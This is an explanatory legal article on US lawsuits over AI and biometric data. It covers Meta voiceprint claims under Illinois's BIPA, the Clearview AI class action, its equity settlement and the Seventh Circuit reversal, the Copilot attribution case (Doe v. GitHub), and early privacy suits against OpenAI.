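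*Delgado v. Meta* has gone further. An Illinois woman alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio features such as dictation and calls on Facebook and Messenger. Meta first argued that California law, which has nothing like BIPA, governed the dispute. Judge Susan Illston disagreed in 2024, writing that applying California law would mean "a complete negation" of Illinois residents' biometric protections, according to Courthouse News. She also found the voiceprint claim plausible, partly because Meta held patents on methods for making voiceprints from audio.

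After the two sides had exchanged evidence, Meta asked for summary judgment, arguing that it had only stored recordings and had never used them to identify the plaintiff. Illston refused in May 2026, and the court unsealed her ruling in June. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes the central passage, in which Illston reasoned that it does not matter whether Meta identified the plaintiff by her voice, because "BIPA applies if it could." The plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and match them to people by probability. Illston left a jury to decide whether that made identification possible, and she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

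Meta immediately asked permission to appeal. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), it wanted a higher court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint merely because the company has the technology to turn it into something else that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker. The objection has some force. If owning the right software is enough, a large technology company may hold a voiceprint of everyone whose voice it has on file, and the act's separate mention of voiceprints would lose much of its meaning. Illston denied permission in July, ruling that the Zellmer decision already supplied the test, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Zellmer lost because Facebook had nothing to match his face to, whereas Delgado is a user with an account.

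In August the plaintiff asked Illston to certify a class of Illinois residents who had posted Facebook videos containing their voices or sent unencrypted audio or video messages on Messenger, as MLex reports in *Plaintiff seeks class certification in US case against Meta over voiceprints* (2026). The class could be very large because it would include nearly anyone in Illinois who has posted a Facebook video of themselves talking.

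Identification is easier to prove when a product is designed to recognise people. In June 2026, a judge certified classes over the face scans in Apple's Photos app. Another judge had earlier certified a class of 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa assistant. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), the Alexa users had all enrolled in Voice ID, a feature that recognises speakers, and seen the same disclosures. In two further suits, plaintiffs allege that the notetaking apps Fireflies.ai and Otter.ai make voiceprints to work out who said what in a meeting, according to Paul Hastings' *Double Trouble*. None of these claims depends on whether a company trained a model on the data.

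*Delgado* helps the journalists and narrators because Illston considered everything Meta could do with a recording, including by using its account data. If other judges do the same, the plaintiffs won't have to show that a speech model alone can identify them. An audiobook usually comes with its narrator's name, so a company that kept the names with the audio could easily link a voice to a person. If the company discarded the names and kept only the trained model, the plaintiffs would be closer to Zellmer's position. They will probably need discovery to find out which happened.

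People outside Illinois have fewer options. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Californian's suit alleging that Meta had collected his voiceprint when he used Messenger, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). His complaint resembled Delgado's but was brought under an anti-hacking law.

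## What did the Clearview case win, and for whom?

Facebook defeated Zellmer's claim because its numbers could not identify him. Clearview AI would struggle to make that argument because it sells a service that identifies strangers. Even so, no one has yet received money from the class action against it. The clearest gain came from a separate suit, in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private customers.

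### How Clearview works

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Its software scrapes photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a "facial vector", a kind of faceprint. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software looks for matching vectors. It returns other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion.

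Clearview had collected about three billion images when *The New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, and about ten billion by October 2021. Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* puts the number of licensees at about 2,200, including police forces, companies and individuals. The plaintiffs alleged that Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

The class action is mainly about building and selling Clearview's face database, not training a model. Plaintiffs in a separate California suit allege that Clearview also used the pictures to train its algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected*. The class still alleges an ingestion harm, because its members object that Clearview measured their faces without asking, whether or not anyone ever searched for them.

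### Five groups and sixteen claims

The first federal suit was filed four days after the exposé. The eleven cases ended up before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago, where the plaintiffs combined them into one complaint. The nationwide class covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was or had been in the database. Residents of four states also belonged to subclasses with claims under their own states' laws.

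| Group | Claims | What members could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Seven under BIPA | Statutory damages and an injunction |
| California | Four: unfair competition, commercial use of identity, right of publicity, constitutional privacy | $750 or actual losses for commercial use of identity; an injunction |
| Virginia | Two: unauthorised use of a picture, computer trespass | Damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction |
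| New York | One: use of a picture without written consent | Actual losses and an injunction |
| Nationwide | Two: unjust enrichment, and a declaration that Clearview broke the law | Clearview's unjust profits and a nationwide injunction |

Someone in Ohio therefore had no privacy statute to rely on, only the argument that Clearview had unfairly profited from their face.

The plaintiffs also sued the department store Macy's as the representative of a defendant class of private businesses that had used Clearview for security. Macy's turned out not to have held any biometric data itself, and its contract with Clearview excluded data on Illinois residents. The settlement released Macy's without requiring it to contribute.

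In *Thornley v. Clearview AI*, a plaintiff got her case sent back to state court by showing that she lacked standing to sue in federal court, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

### The free speech defence

Clearview argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its business. It said it merely collected public photographs, made vectors from them and compared those with images from the police, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine’s Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI’s First Amendment Arguments* (2022). The argument isn't frivolous, because journalists and researchers also copy and analyse public material, and requiring them to get everyone's consent first would prevent a lot of useful work.

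Two Illinois judges rejected Clearview's First Amendment defense. In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson, who was hearing the ACLU's suit in state court, ruled that BIPA's consent requirement restricts speech no more than necessary, because it gives people back control over their own biometrics. When Clearview complained that the law hurt its business model, Meyerson replied that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal in every state, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

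Coleman reached the same result in the class action in February 2022. She reasoned that the photographs were public but the faceprints Clearview extracted from them were not. As Inside Privacy explains, she treated the business as part speech and part conduct. She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which lets a law burden speech somewhat if it serves an important public interest. Coleman also refused to dismiss the Illinois claims on territorial grounds. Clearview said it did the scraping in New York, but the plaintiffs alleged that it had contracts with hundreds of Illinois organisations, a connection to the state that Microsoft lacked in the Diversity in Faces case. She did dismiss some claims, including one for unjust enrichment under New York law, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action for Alleged Violations* (2022) reports.

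In the California suit, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, Clearview invoked a state law that lets defendants quickly end suits meant to silence speech on public issues. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis in 2022, though Techdirt's *California Court Denies Facial Recognition Pariah Clearview’s Anti-SLAPP Motion* (2022) notes that the scraping itself was perhaps protected. Clearview appealed, arguing that supplying information to the police helps the government deliberate. Bloomberg Law reports that the appeals court ruled against Clearview in May 2025, finding that the company's interest was commercial.

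These rulings only let the cases continue, so they don't settle the constitutional question. But they suggest that copying public material is easier to defend as speech than measuring the bodies of the people in it. That distinction would help a developer that trains on scraped text more than one that extracts faceprints.

### What the ACLU won

The ACLU sued in May 2020 with five other organisations, including groups that work with survivors of sexual assault, sex workers and Latina women. It was not a class action, and the plaintiffs asked for an injunction rather than damages. They settled two years later, and a judge signed the order on 11 May 2022. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* has five main terms:

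- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to the database anywhere in the United States. The ban is permanent, with exceptions for access that BIPA would allow anyway.
- For five years, Clearview may not serve Illinois state or local agencies, including the police, or any private organisation in Illinois.
- For the same five years, Clearview must try to filter out pictures whose location data place them in Illinois.
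- Illinois residents can opt out by uploading a photograph of themselves. Clearview uses it to block them from search results and, as far as it can, to avoid collecting more pictures of them. The company agreed to spend $50,000 advertising this.
- Clearview must delete the vectors it held before it stopped serving private customers, once it no longer has to preserve them as evidence in other suits.

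The deletion term has limited effect because the agreement lets Clearview create the same vectors again while it operates under a BIPA exemption, presumably the one for government contractors. Clearview said it was operating under that exemption, and the plaintiffs acknowledged that it would recreate the vectors or already had. Opting out is also awkward because it requires people to send Clearview a picture of their face.

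The people in the database got no money, the ACLU's lawyers got $250,000, and Clearview admitted nothing. The ACLU called the deal a "big win" and Clearview's legal representative called it "a huge win for Clearview AI", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company*. Both claims had some basis, because the deal kept the tool away from stalkers, abusive partners and most shops but let Clearview keep its government customers outside Illinois.

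By March 2025 Clearview offered opt-outs to residents of twelve states, eleven of which had gained them later by passing privacy laws. People elsewhere had no right to opt out, and the class action was the obvious way to seek one.

### A share of the company instead of cash

The first settlement talks in the class action failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment that Clearview could not afford. When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a stake in the company. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a new way to recover money from companies that cannot pay a judgment.

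The class would have received a payment equal to 23% of Clearview's value if the company floated on the stock market, merged or was sold, but its members would not have become ordinary shareholders. Sidney Schenkier, a retired judge and the court-appointed settlement master, could instead sell the class's right to a third party or, until 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

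The lawyers could take up to 39.1% of any money from the settlement. The rest would go to people who filed claims, with ten shares for each Illinois resident, five for each resident of California, New York or Virginia, and one for each claimant from elsewhere.

Coleman relied on an estimate that Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024. At that price:

1. The 23% stake is worth $51.75 million.
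2. The lawyers' maximum is about $20.2 million, leaving about $31.5 million.
3. Suppose 100,000 people claim: 20,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from elsewhere. These numbers are invented, though the total is within the 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims the administrator expected.
4. Those claimants hold 200,000, 150,000 and 50,000 shares, or 400,000 in all. Each share is worth about $79.

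The table shows how payments change with the number of claims. It uses the same invented mix of states and leaves out small awards to the class representatives.

| Valid claims | Illinois resident | California, New York or Virginia resident | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | $1,212 | $606 | $121 |
| 100,000 | $788 | $394 | $79 |
| 125,000 | $630 | $315 | $63 |

An Illinois resident would receive more than the roughly $345 that Facebook claimants could expect. But the payments are this large only because few people were likely to claim, even though the class included virtually anyone whose face had been online. If ten million people had claimed in the same proportions, a share would have been worth 79 cents.

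Participation was low partly because class members were hard to notify. Clearview had billions of faces but no list of names and addresses, so the administrator advertised online. It estimated that the ads reached 70% of American adults.

The cash option was harder to value because Coleman had not examined Clearview's revenue. For the cash to match the $51.75 million stake, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue between her approval in March 2025 and the deadline, or roughly $120 million a year.

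### Why the appeals court rejected the settlement

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, two members of the nationwide class, appealed with the help of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group. They objected to the settlement's lack of an injunction, its uncertain payment and the way it divided the money. The Seventh Circuit agreed only with the last objection and overturned the settlement's approval on that ground in July 2026.

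Hamilton explained that BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction because only Illinois residents had sued under it. The ACLU settlement had also secured much of what Illinois residents might have won. Everyone else depended mainly on unjust enrichment, for which the usual remedy is money.

A nationwide injunction would also have been difficult because states have different rules about what a plaintiff must prove to show unjust enrichment and what a court can then order. Suppose Clearview's scraping were unlawful in Ohio but lawful in Texas. An order to stop everywhere would impose Ohio's rule on Texas, while an order limited to Ohioans would require Clearview to work out which faces were theirs.

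The court also accepted payment in equity. The stake's value was uncertain, as it is with any company, and might have risen or fallen. The same court had approved a settlement in 2002 that gave a class its own start-up company. But Hamilton told Coleman to examine Clearview's finances herself if the parties proposed a similar deal again, because class members might actually receive the cash option.

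#### Nobody represented the nationwide class alone

The settlement failed because of a rule from *Amchem Products v. Windsor*, a 1997 Supreme Court case about asbestos. The class there included people who were already ill, who wanted generous payments immediately, and people who had only been exposed, who wanted money kept in reserve in case they became ill later. The Supreme Court held that these groups were not protected well enough because the class representatives had acted for the whole class, with nobody responsible for each group separately.

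If groups in a class have a fundamental conflict, each needs its own representative and lawyer. Small or hypothetical differences don't trigger this rule. Dividing a fixed sum easily creates a conflict, because every dollar paid to one group leaves less for the others.

Every representative who approved the Clearview deal belonged to both the nationwide class and a favoured state subclass. With 100,000 claimants, equal shares would give each person $315. The ten-five-one split instead gives an Illinois resident $788 and an Ohioan $79. A representative from Illinois could therefore gain personally from a deal that was poor for the nationwide class.

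Coleman had approved the split because it followed the strength of the claims. Hamilton thought she was probably right to rank the Illinois claims first and the nationwide claims last, but that this ranking didn't show that ten, five and one were the right numbers of shares. Giving members of only the nationwide class two shares each instead of one would raise their payment in the example to $140 and lower an Illinois resident's to $700. The court said it could not tell whether the existing split was fair, because nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get least.

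A separate representative offers modest protection. One might have won an Ohioan another $60, but could not have strengthened the claim or forced Clearview to stop. Still, the court was right to require one, because the people with the weakest claims are the easiest to trade away. The court also kept the burden manageable by saying that the nationwide class doesn't need a separate representative for every state.

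#### All eight original representatives refused the deal

None of the eight people who had been representing the class agreed to the settlement. Lead counsel, the law firm Loevy & Loevy, blamed disagreements with those people's lawyers. It said the lawyers had variously wanted to settle for an injunction, keep litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursue Clearview's customers. By then the firm no longer represented any of the eight, because a departing lawyer had taken them along as clients.

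The firm found four new representatives, who joined the case in May 2024. The two sides had already negotiated the deal by then, and they filed it for approval in June. Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to consider the reasons for it if another settlement comes before her.

The refusals don't prove that the deal was bad, since representatives can be unrealistic. One stubborn person should not be able to block a settlement that helps millions. But if lawyers can replace every representative who refuses a settlement, requiring their approval doesn't protect anyone.

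*Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, advises companies to expect each group with conflicting interests to need its own representative and lawyer in the negotiations. That could make nationwide settlements over scraped data slower and more expensive. Lawyers can avoid much of the problem by suing on behalf of people in only one state, as Loevy & Loevy did in its 2026 voice suit against Meta.

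### Should victims profit from the company they sued?

The moral objection to the deal is that people sued because Clearview took their faces, and the settlement would have paid them more if the company sold searches of those faces to more customers. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* argues that the deal effectively required class members to endorse the activity they had called unlawful. Schaack also worries about turning victims into shareholders and wants judges to apply stricter standards to such settlements.

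The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal before Coleman, and a slightly larger group supported the appeal. They called the money speculative and objected to the lack of an injunction. They said the settlement should at least let everyone in the nationwide class opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

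The first of the Seventh Circuit's two main replies was that the realistic alternative to an equity stake was bankruptcy. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, reported that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. Some lenders had a claim on its technology and would be paid before the class, so class members might win at trial and still get nothing.

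That reply is convincing for people who wanted money, but one objector wanted the company to stop. "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt," she wrote. Bankruptcy might not have ended the technology's use, though, because the lenders, with a claim on it, could perhaps have sold it to someone else.

Second, the court replied that the class's privacy claims were untested and that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview was clearly violating. It said that debates about face recognition belonged to legislatures. Even the attorneys general did not want to stop the police from using the database.

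This justifies settling without shutting Clearview down, but it is a weaker answer to the request for an opt-out. Coleman thought she had no legal basis for adding a nationwide opt-out and that doing so would usurp the legislatures' role. But parties can agree to terms that a judge could not impose. The ACLU had obtained a permanent nationwide ban under an Illinois statute, even though that statute could not support a nationwide injunction by Coleman's reasoning. Clearview already ran opt-outs in twelve states, and extending them to the rest would not have ended its business. It is unclear whether Clearview would have agreed to this, or would have demanded a smaller payment in return.

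The objection to profit itself seems weaker than it first appears, because a possible payment of $79 is unlikely to make anyone support more surveillance. The settlement would also have taken nearly a quarter of the company's value from its owners, whereas Facebook's $650 million settlement was less than 1% of its market value. The Clearview deal was therefore a severe penalty, if the owners ever had to pay it. Schaack suggests a market where members who would rather not wait or benefit from Clearview's growth could sell their shares to other members. Hamilton called the idea "intriguing".

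### Where the litigation stands

The ruling sent the parties back to negotiate, as Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reported in July 2026. They can propose a revised equity deal or a different kind of settlement. No new settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The California case may produce a verdict first. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* gives a trial date of 1 March 2027 in Alameda County. It would be the first time a jury heard a case against Clearview. Two months later, the five-year ban in the ACLU settlement expires, and Clearview can again offer its database to the Illinois police.

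## What did the Copilot case decide about code that a model repeats?

The suit over Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, became mostly a dispute about the code the model generates, whereas the Clearview class objected to what a company took from its members. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Copilot does not violate a federal ban on removing authors' names and notices when it generates code without them. The judges did not decide whether GitHub and OpenAI could lawfully train on the original code.

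### Free code with a condition

Programmers who release open-source software let anyone use or change their code, but they don't give up their rights. Their licences set conditions, most commonly attribution, which means that anyone who passes on the code must include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence itself. The MIT licence, for example, requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Attribution may matter a lot to programmers who charge nothing for their work, since credit is often all they get in return.

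Microsoft owns GitHub, the world's largest host of open-source code. Miller (2026) explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that Copilot is a paid service that runs on a modified version of OpenAI's coding model, Codex. The programmers say its developers trained it on billions of lines of code, including all the public repositories (project folders) on GitHub.

Copilot reads what a programmer has typed and suggests the most likely continuation, which is usually a new mixture of familiar patterns. But if a passage appeared many times in training, the most likely continuation may be that passage word for word. This is memorisation, in which a model stores training material in a form it can reproduce. Copilot often suggests such code without the author's notice, because programmers tend to put notices at the top of a file or in a separate file rather than beside each function.

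### How often Copilot repeats code

In 2021, before the lawsuit, GitHub engineer Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 employees writing Python. An automatic search flagged 473 of them, about 0.1%, for overlapping substantially with the training code. Ziegler set aside duplicates and passages that most people would write the same way, such as lists of prime numbers. That left 41 cases, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot.

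All 41 passages had appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. So Copilot mostly repeated code that many people had already copied, which makes it hard to say who should be credited for it.

By 2022 GitHub was giving a higher figure, saying that about 1% of suggestions might contain a match longer than roughly 150 characters. The two counts used different definitions of a match, so the higher figure doesn't show that Copilot had become worse.

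In mid-2022 GitHub added a filter that checks each Copilot suggestion and the code around it against public code on GitHub. If the user turns the filter on, Copilot hides suggestions that match over about 150 characters. The programmers objected that the filter did nothing about copies with small changes.

The programmers' suit could not have prompted the filter, because they filed it in November 2022, months after the filter appeared. Their complaint attributed the filter to public criticism. It is harder to judge whether the suit influenced a second feature, which shows users where matching code came from and under what licence. GitHub announced that feature two days before the programmers sued, and about two weeks after one of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, publicly announced an investigation. The threat of a suit may have hurried the announcement, but Ziegler had proposed the same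 idea in 2021, so GitHub might well have built the feature anyway. Neither tool removes anyone's code from the training data.

### From 22 claims to three

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of a proposed class, alleging that Copilot ignored the attribution terms of eleven popular licences. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, reduced their 22 original claims to three in two rounds of rulings.

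| Claims | What the programmers alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's privacy policy and California's consumer privacy law | GitHub mishandled personal information | Dismissed in 2023 |
| Fraud and false designation of origin | The companies misled people about how they used the code or where it came from | Dismissed in 2023 |
| Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence and interference with business | The companies profited unfairly or harmed the programmers' prospects | Dismissed in 2023, and again in 2024 after changes |
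| Removal of notices | Copilot reproduced code without names and licence terms | Dismissed in 2024; the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2026 |
| Breach of open-source licences | Copilot reproduced code without the required attribution | Pending |
| Breach of GitHub's own terms | GitHub sold users' code through Copilot | Pending |

The privacy claims failed because the programmers had not identified any specific private information that the companies had misused. This was hard to claim about public repositories, which their owners had chosen to publish. Tigar let the programmers try again, but they dropped the privacy claims from their next complaint.

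The programmers also had trouble showing that Copilot had harmed them personally. Their first complaint included examples of Codex and Copilot repeating exercises from JavaScript textbooks, but none of the plaintiffs had written those books. Tigar recounted in a January order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) that they had shown a "substantial risk" that Copilot would reproduce their code, which was enough to seek an injunction but not money. They later gave examples of Copilot reproducing code that some of them had written. The defendants objected to the examples, but according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), Tigar suggested that the objections were really about how much the programmers had lost.

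Unjust enrichment and similar claims failed because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying. A programmer therefore can't avoid the requirements of a copyright suit by calling unauthorised copying unfair competition. Contract claims can survive because a licence contains a promise, such as to give credit, that copyright law alone does not require.

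### How the programmers reached $9 billion

The first complaint estimated the damages for missing notices at $9 billion, a figure that *Computer Coders Appeal $9 Billion Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) was still citing when the case reached the appeals court. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Copilot had about 1.2 million users in June 2022.
2. Suppose each user received just one suggestion that reproduced licensed code without its notices.
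3. Each such suggestion left out three things: the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. Counting each omission separately gives 3.6 million violations.
4. The law sets statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. At the minimum, 3.6 million violations cost $9 billion.

The second step is somewhat plausible, because at GitHub's own rate of 1%, someone who saw a hundred suggestions would see one match on average. But a match is not necessarily a violation, since the code might be commonplace or its author might not have required credit. The third step is weaker, because a court could easily treat one suggestion as one violation, which alone would reduce the total to $3 billion.

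The programmers would also have had to identify who owned the code in each violation. Ziegler found that when Copilot repeats code, it is mostly code that has been widely copied, which suggests that identifying the owners would have been difficult. The $9 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the case was worth.

### What the law says about removing a notice

The claim behind this figure relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the names, notices and licence terms attached to a work. It prohibits three things:

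- intentionally removing or altering CMI
- distributing CMI, knowing that someone has altered it without permission
- distributing works or copies of them, knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without permission

The person must also know, or have good reason to know, that this will help or hide copyright infringement.

As EFF (2025) pointed out, the programmers never accused the companies of copyright infringement itself. The complaint doesn't explain this choice, but section 1202 has clear advantages. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and register it early to claim statutory damages. Few open-source programmers do either. An infringement suit would also have let the companies argue fair use, which permits some copying without consent. Infringement claims can still be valuable. A group of book authors brought them against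 Anthropic and obtained a $1.5 billion settlement.

In January 2024 Tigar ruled that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work, a rule lawyers call the identicality requirement. The programmers had acknowledged that Copilot more often modifies code than repeats it exactly, so he dismissed the claim. The programmers tried again, citing research on how models memorise training data. Tigar was unconvinced, partly because the same research had found that Copilot rarely repeats memorised code in ordinary use. He dismissed the claim permanently that June but let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over.

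### Must the copy be identical?

The programmers argued that nothing in the wording or purpose of section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. If only identical copies counted, a company could delete an author's name, rename one variable and escape liability. The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations supported the programmers. Publishers have a similar concern, because someone who copies an article without credit can change a few words.

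The defendants replied that the programmers had misrepresented the argument they were attacking. They said the question was whether anyone had removed a notice from an existing work, no matter how similar the two pieces of code were.

EFF worried that a right of attribution independent of copyright infringement would have effects well beyond AI, since people could be liable just because their work resembled someone else's and lacked that person's name. EFF and Public Knowledge, another digital-rights group, defended the identicality requirement in a joint brief (2025). The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two technology-industry groups, Chamber of Progress and CCIA, also supported the defendants.

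In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers denied wanting such a right. The statute's knowledge requirement gave them a reasonable answer, since it protects people who innocently leave out a name. But it doesn't fully meet EFF's concern, because the threat of $2,500 per omission could still make people settle weak claims.

Authors Alliance (2025), a group that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, proposed a middle position: section 1202(b) would apply to exact copies and large excerpts but not to new adaptations. This would cover someone who copies most of a program and deletes the author's name, without requiring everyone who adapts an idea to credit its source. It seems a better rule than strict identicality, although courts would have to decide how large an excerpt must be.

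### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Miller had seemed doubtful about the programmers' standing at oral argument in February 2026. Courthouse News quotes the judge telling their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, that they needed to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their work without attribution. But in September, Miller and the other two judges agreed that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The programmers had included near-verbatim copies of their own code and alleged that the problem was getting worse as the model grew. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a New York judge had dismissed a claim over missing notices for lack of standing.

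The programmers still lost on Copilot's output. Miller reasoned that someone who creates a new work without CMI has not "removed" or "altered" anything. A person who memorises a poem and later writes it out without the poet's name may be infringing copyright, but hasn't removed the name from any copy. On this view, Copilot is similar because it generates code from learned patterns rather than opening a stored file and deleting the heading.

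*US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the court's refusal to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims". *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomes the ruling on EFF's behalf as a win for internet users and programmers.

Under the ruling, plaintiffs must now allege facts showing that someone removed or altered the copyright management information on a copy of an existing work, not just that two pieces of code match closely. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that this happened. So a company can't escape liability just by renaming a variable after deleting a notice. But even an exact match won't be enough if the model generated the code from scratch.

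This reading of "remove" is sensible, but it leaves programmers with a real grievance. Someone who receives a programmer's code from Copilot doesn't learn who wrote it or what the licence requires, whether a person deleted the notice or the model never produced it. The remedy may be an ordinary infringement suit. Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that the opinion leaves room for generated code to infringe copyright.

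### The question about training that nobody answered

The programmers' second theory was that the companies stripped notices from the code while preparing it for training. This is a claim of ingestion harm, since the violation would be complete before Copilot suggested anything. Panuccio made this argument at the February hearing, telling the judges that the companies had copied the code, stripped its CMI and trained the programs to ignore or remove such information.

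The judges declined to consider the theory because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier. They wrote that the complaint was not about training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* also reports that the programmers had not given the court enough notice of the theory.

The programmers had one piece of evidence about how the companies had changed Copilot. Early versions sometimes suggested the text of an open-source licence when a programmer opened an empty file. GitHub later stopped Copilot from making suggestions until a file contained some text, and the programmers argued that this showed an intention to suppress notices. In 2023 Judge Tigar found it reasonable to infer that the companies had designed the programs to remove copyright management information (CMI) from code they reproduced. The evidence seems thin, because a licence suggested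 for an empty file isn't attached to anyone's code. It also concerns Copilot's suggestions, so it does little to show whether anyone deleted notices from the training data.

Other plaintiffs are testing the training theory, with mixed results. In December 2025 a New York judge let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright management information (CMI). Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed an artist's proposed class action over notices allegedly removed from art used to train Meta's AI. The artist may amend the complaint.

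The day after the Copilot ruling came out, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright management information from song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). The judge in that case had scheduled a hearing for 21 October. Even if Anthropic wins on that point, it still faces the publishers' separate claim that it infringed copyright in 499 sets of lyrics. The Copilot programmers never made an infringement claim.

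### What the programmers can still win

The two contract claims remain before Tigar, and one concerns the open-source licences. Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, told Vaughan-Nichols that nearly all such licences clearly require people to keep the notice and attribution. The programmers still have to show that Copilot's suggestions fall under those terms. For example, a few repeated lines may not be a "substantial portion" of a program under the MIT licence.

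The other claim concerns GitHub's terms of service, which let GitHub copy and analyse users' code to run its service. This permission "does not grant GitHub the right to sell Your Content", and the programmers argue that charging for Copilot amounts to selling their code. GitHub can answer that it sells a tool trained on the code, not the code itself. The programmers' argument is stronger when Copilot returns a long passage unchanged than when it suggests something new.

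Neither claim carries the $2,500 minimum that produced the $9 billion estimate. Programmers who gave their code away will find it hard to prove that a missing credit cost them money. An order requiring Copilot to provide attribution might be worth more to them, and GitHub's feature for identifying matching code suggests that attribution is at least partly feasible.

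## What became of the suits over chatbots and assistants?

The Copilot programmers could show a judge copies of their own code, but people who sue over personal data in chatbots rarely have such evidence. No US court appears to have decided whether training a chatbot on someone's posts or messages violates their privacy. The first suits, filed in 2023, were about material scraped from the web and failed before any judge reached that question. Most later suits are about users' own conversations. Several of these rely on wiretap law, where the main issue is who was listening, and plaintiffs can sometimes show that without examining the model.

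### The scraping suits of 2023

Sixteen people sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in June 2023. They alleged that the companies had scraped private information from hundreds of millions of internet users to train ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. According to Fortune (2023), they also alleged that OpenAI collected data through other companies' apps with ChatGPT built in, including locations from Snapchat, financial information from Stripe and private conversations from Slack.

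Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes wiretapping and hacking claims over what users typed, plus a biometric privacy (BIPA) claim from the Illinois plaintiffs. They said OpenAI had taken face measurements from scraped photographs and that DALL-E could not exist without them. No judge ruled on these claims. Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs dropped the case on 15 September but kept the right to file again.

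Ten days earlier, two people known as A.T. and J.H. had filed a similar suit against the same companies, in the case that became *Cousart v. OpenAI*. They asked to stay anonymous because other people suing these companies, apparently including the Copilot programmers, had received death threats. Morgan & Morgan's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) made eleven claims for them. Some treated personal information as property and scraping as larceny or conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's belongings. That argument is hard to win because a post stays where it was after someone copies it.

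The complaint opened with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the last big event in the history of civilisation. It went on to discuss autonomous weapons and malware, and cited thalidomide, asbestos and leaded petrol as earlier technologies released without safeguards. It had grown from 117 pages to 204 by the time Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page ruling on 24 May 2024. *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024) quotes his objection that "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations" made it nearly impossible to assess the legal claims. *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (Mealey's, 2024) reports his view that the policy concerns were better suited to a town hall than a courtroom.

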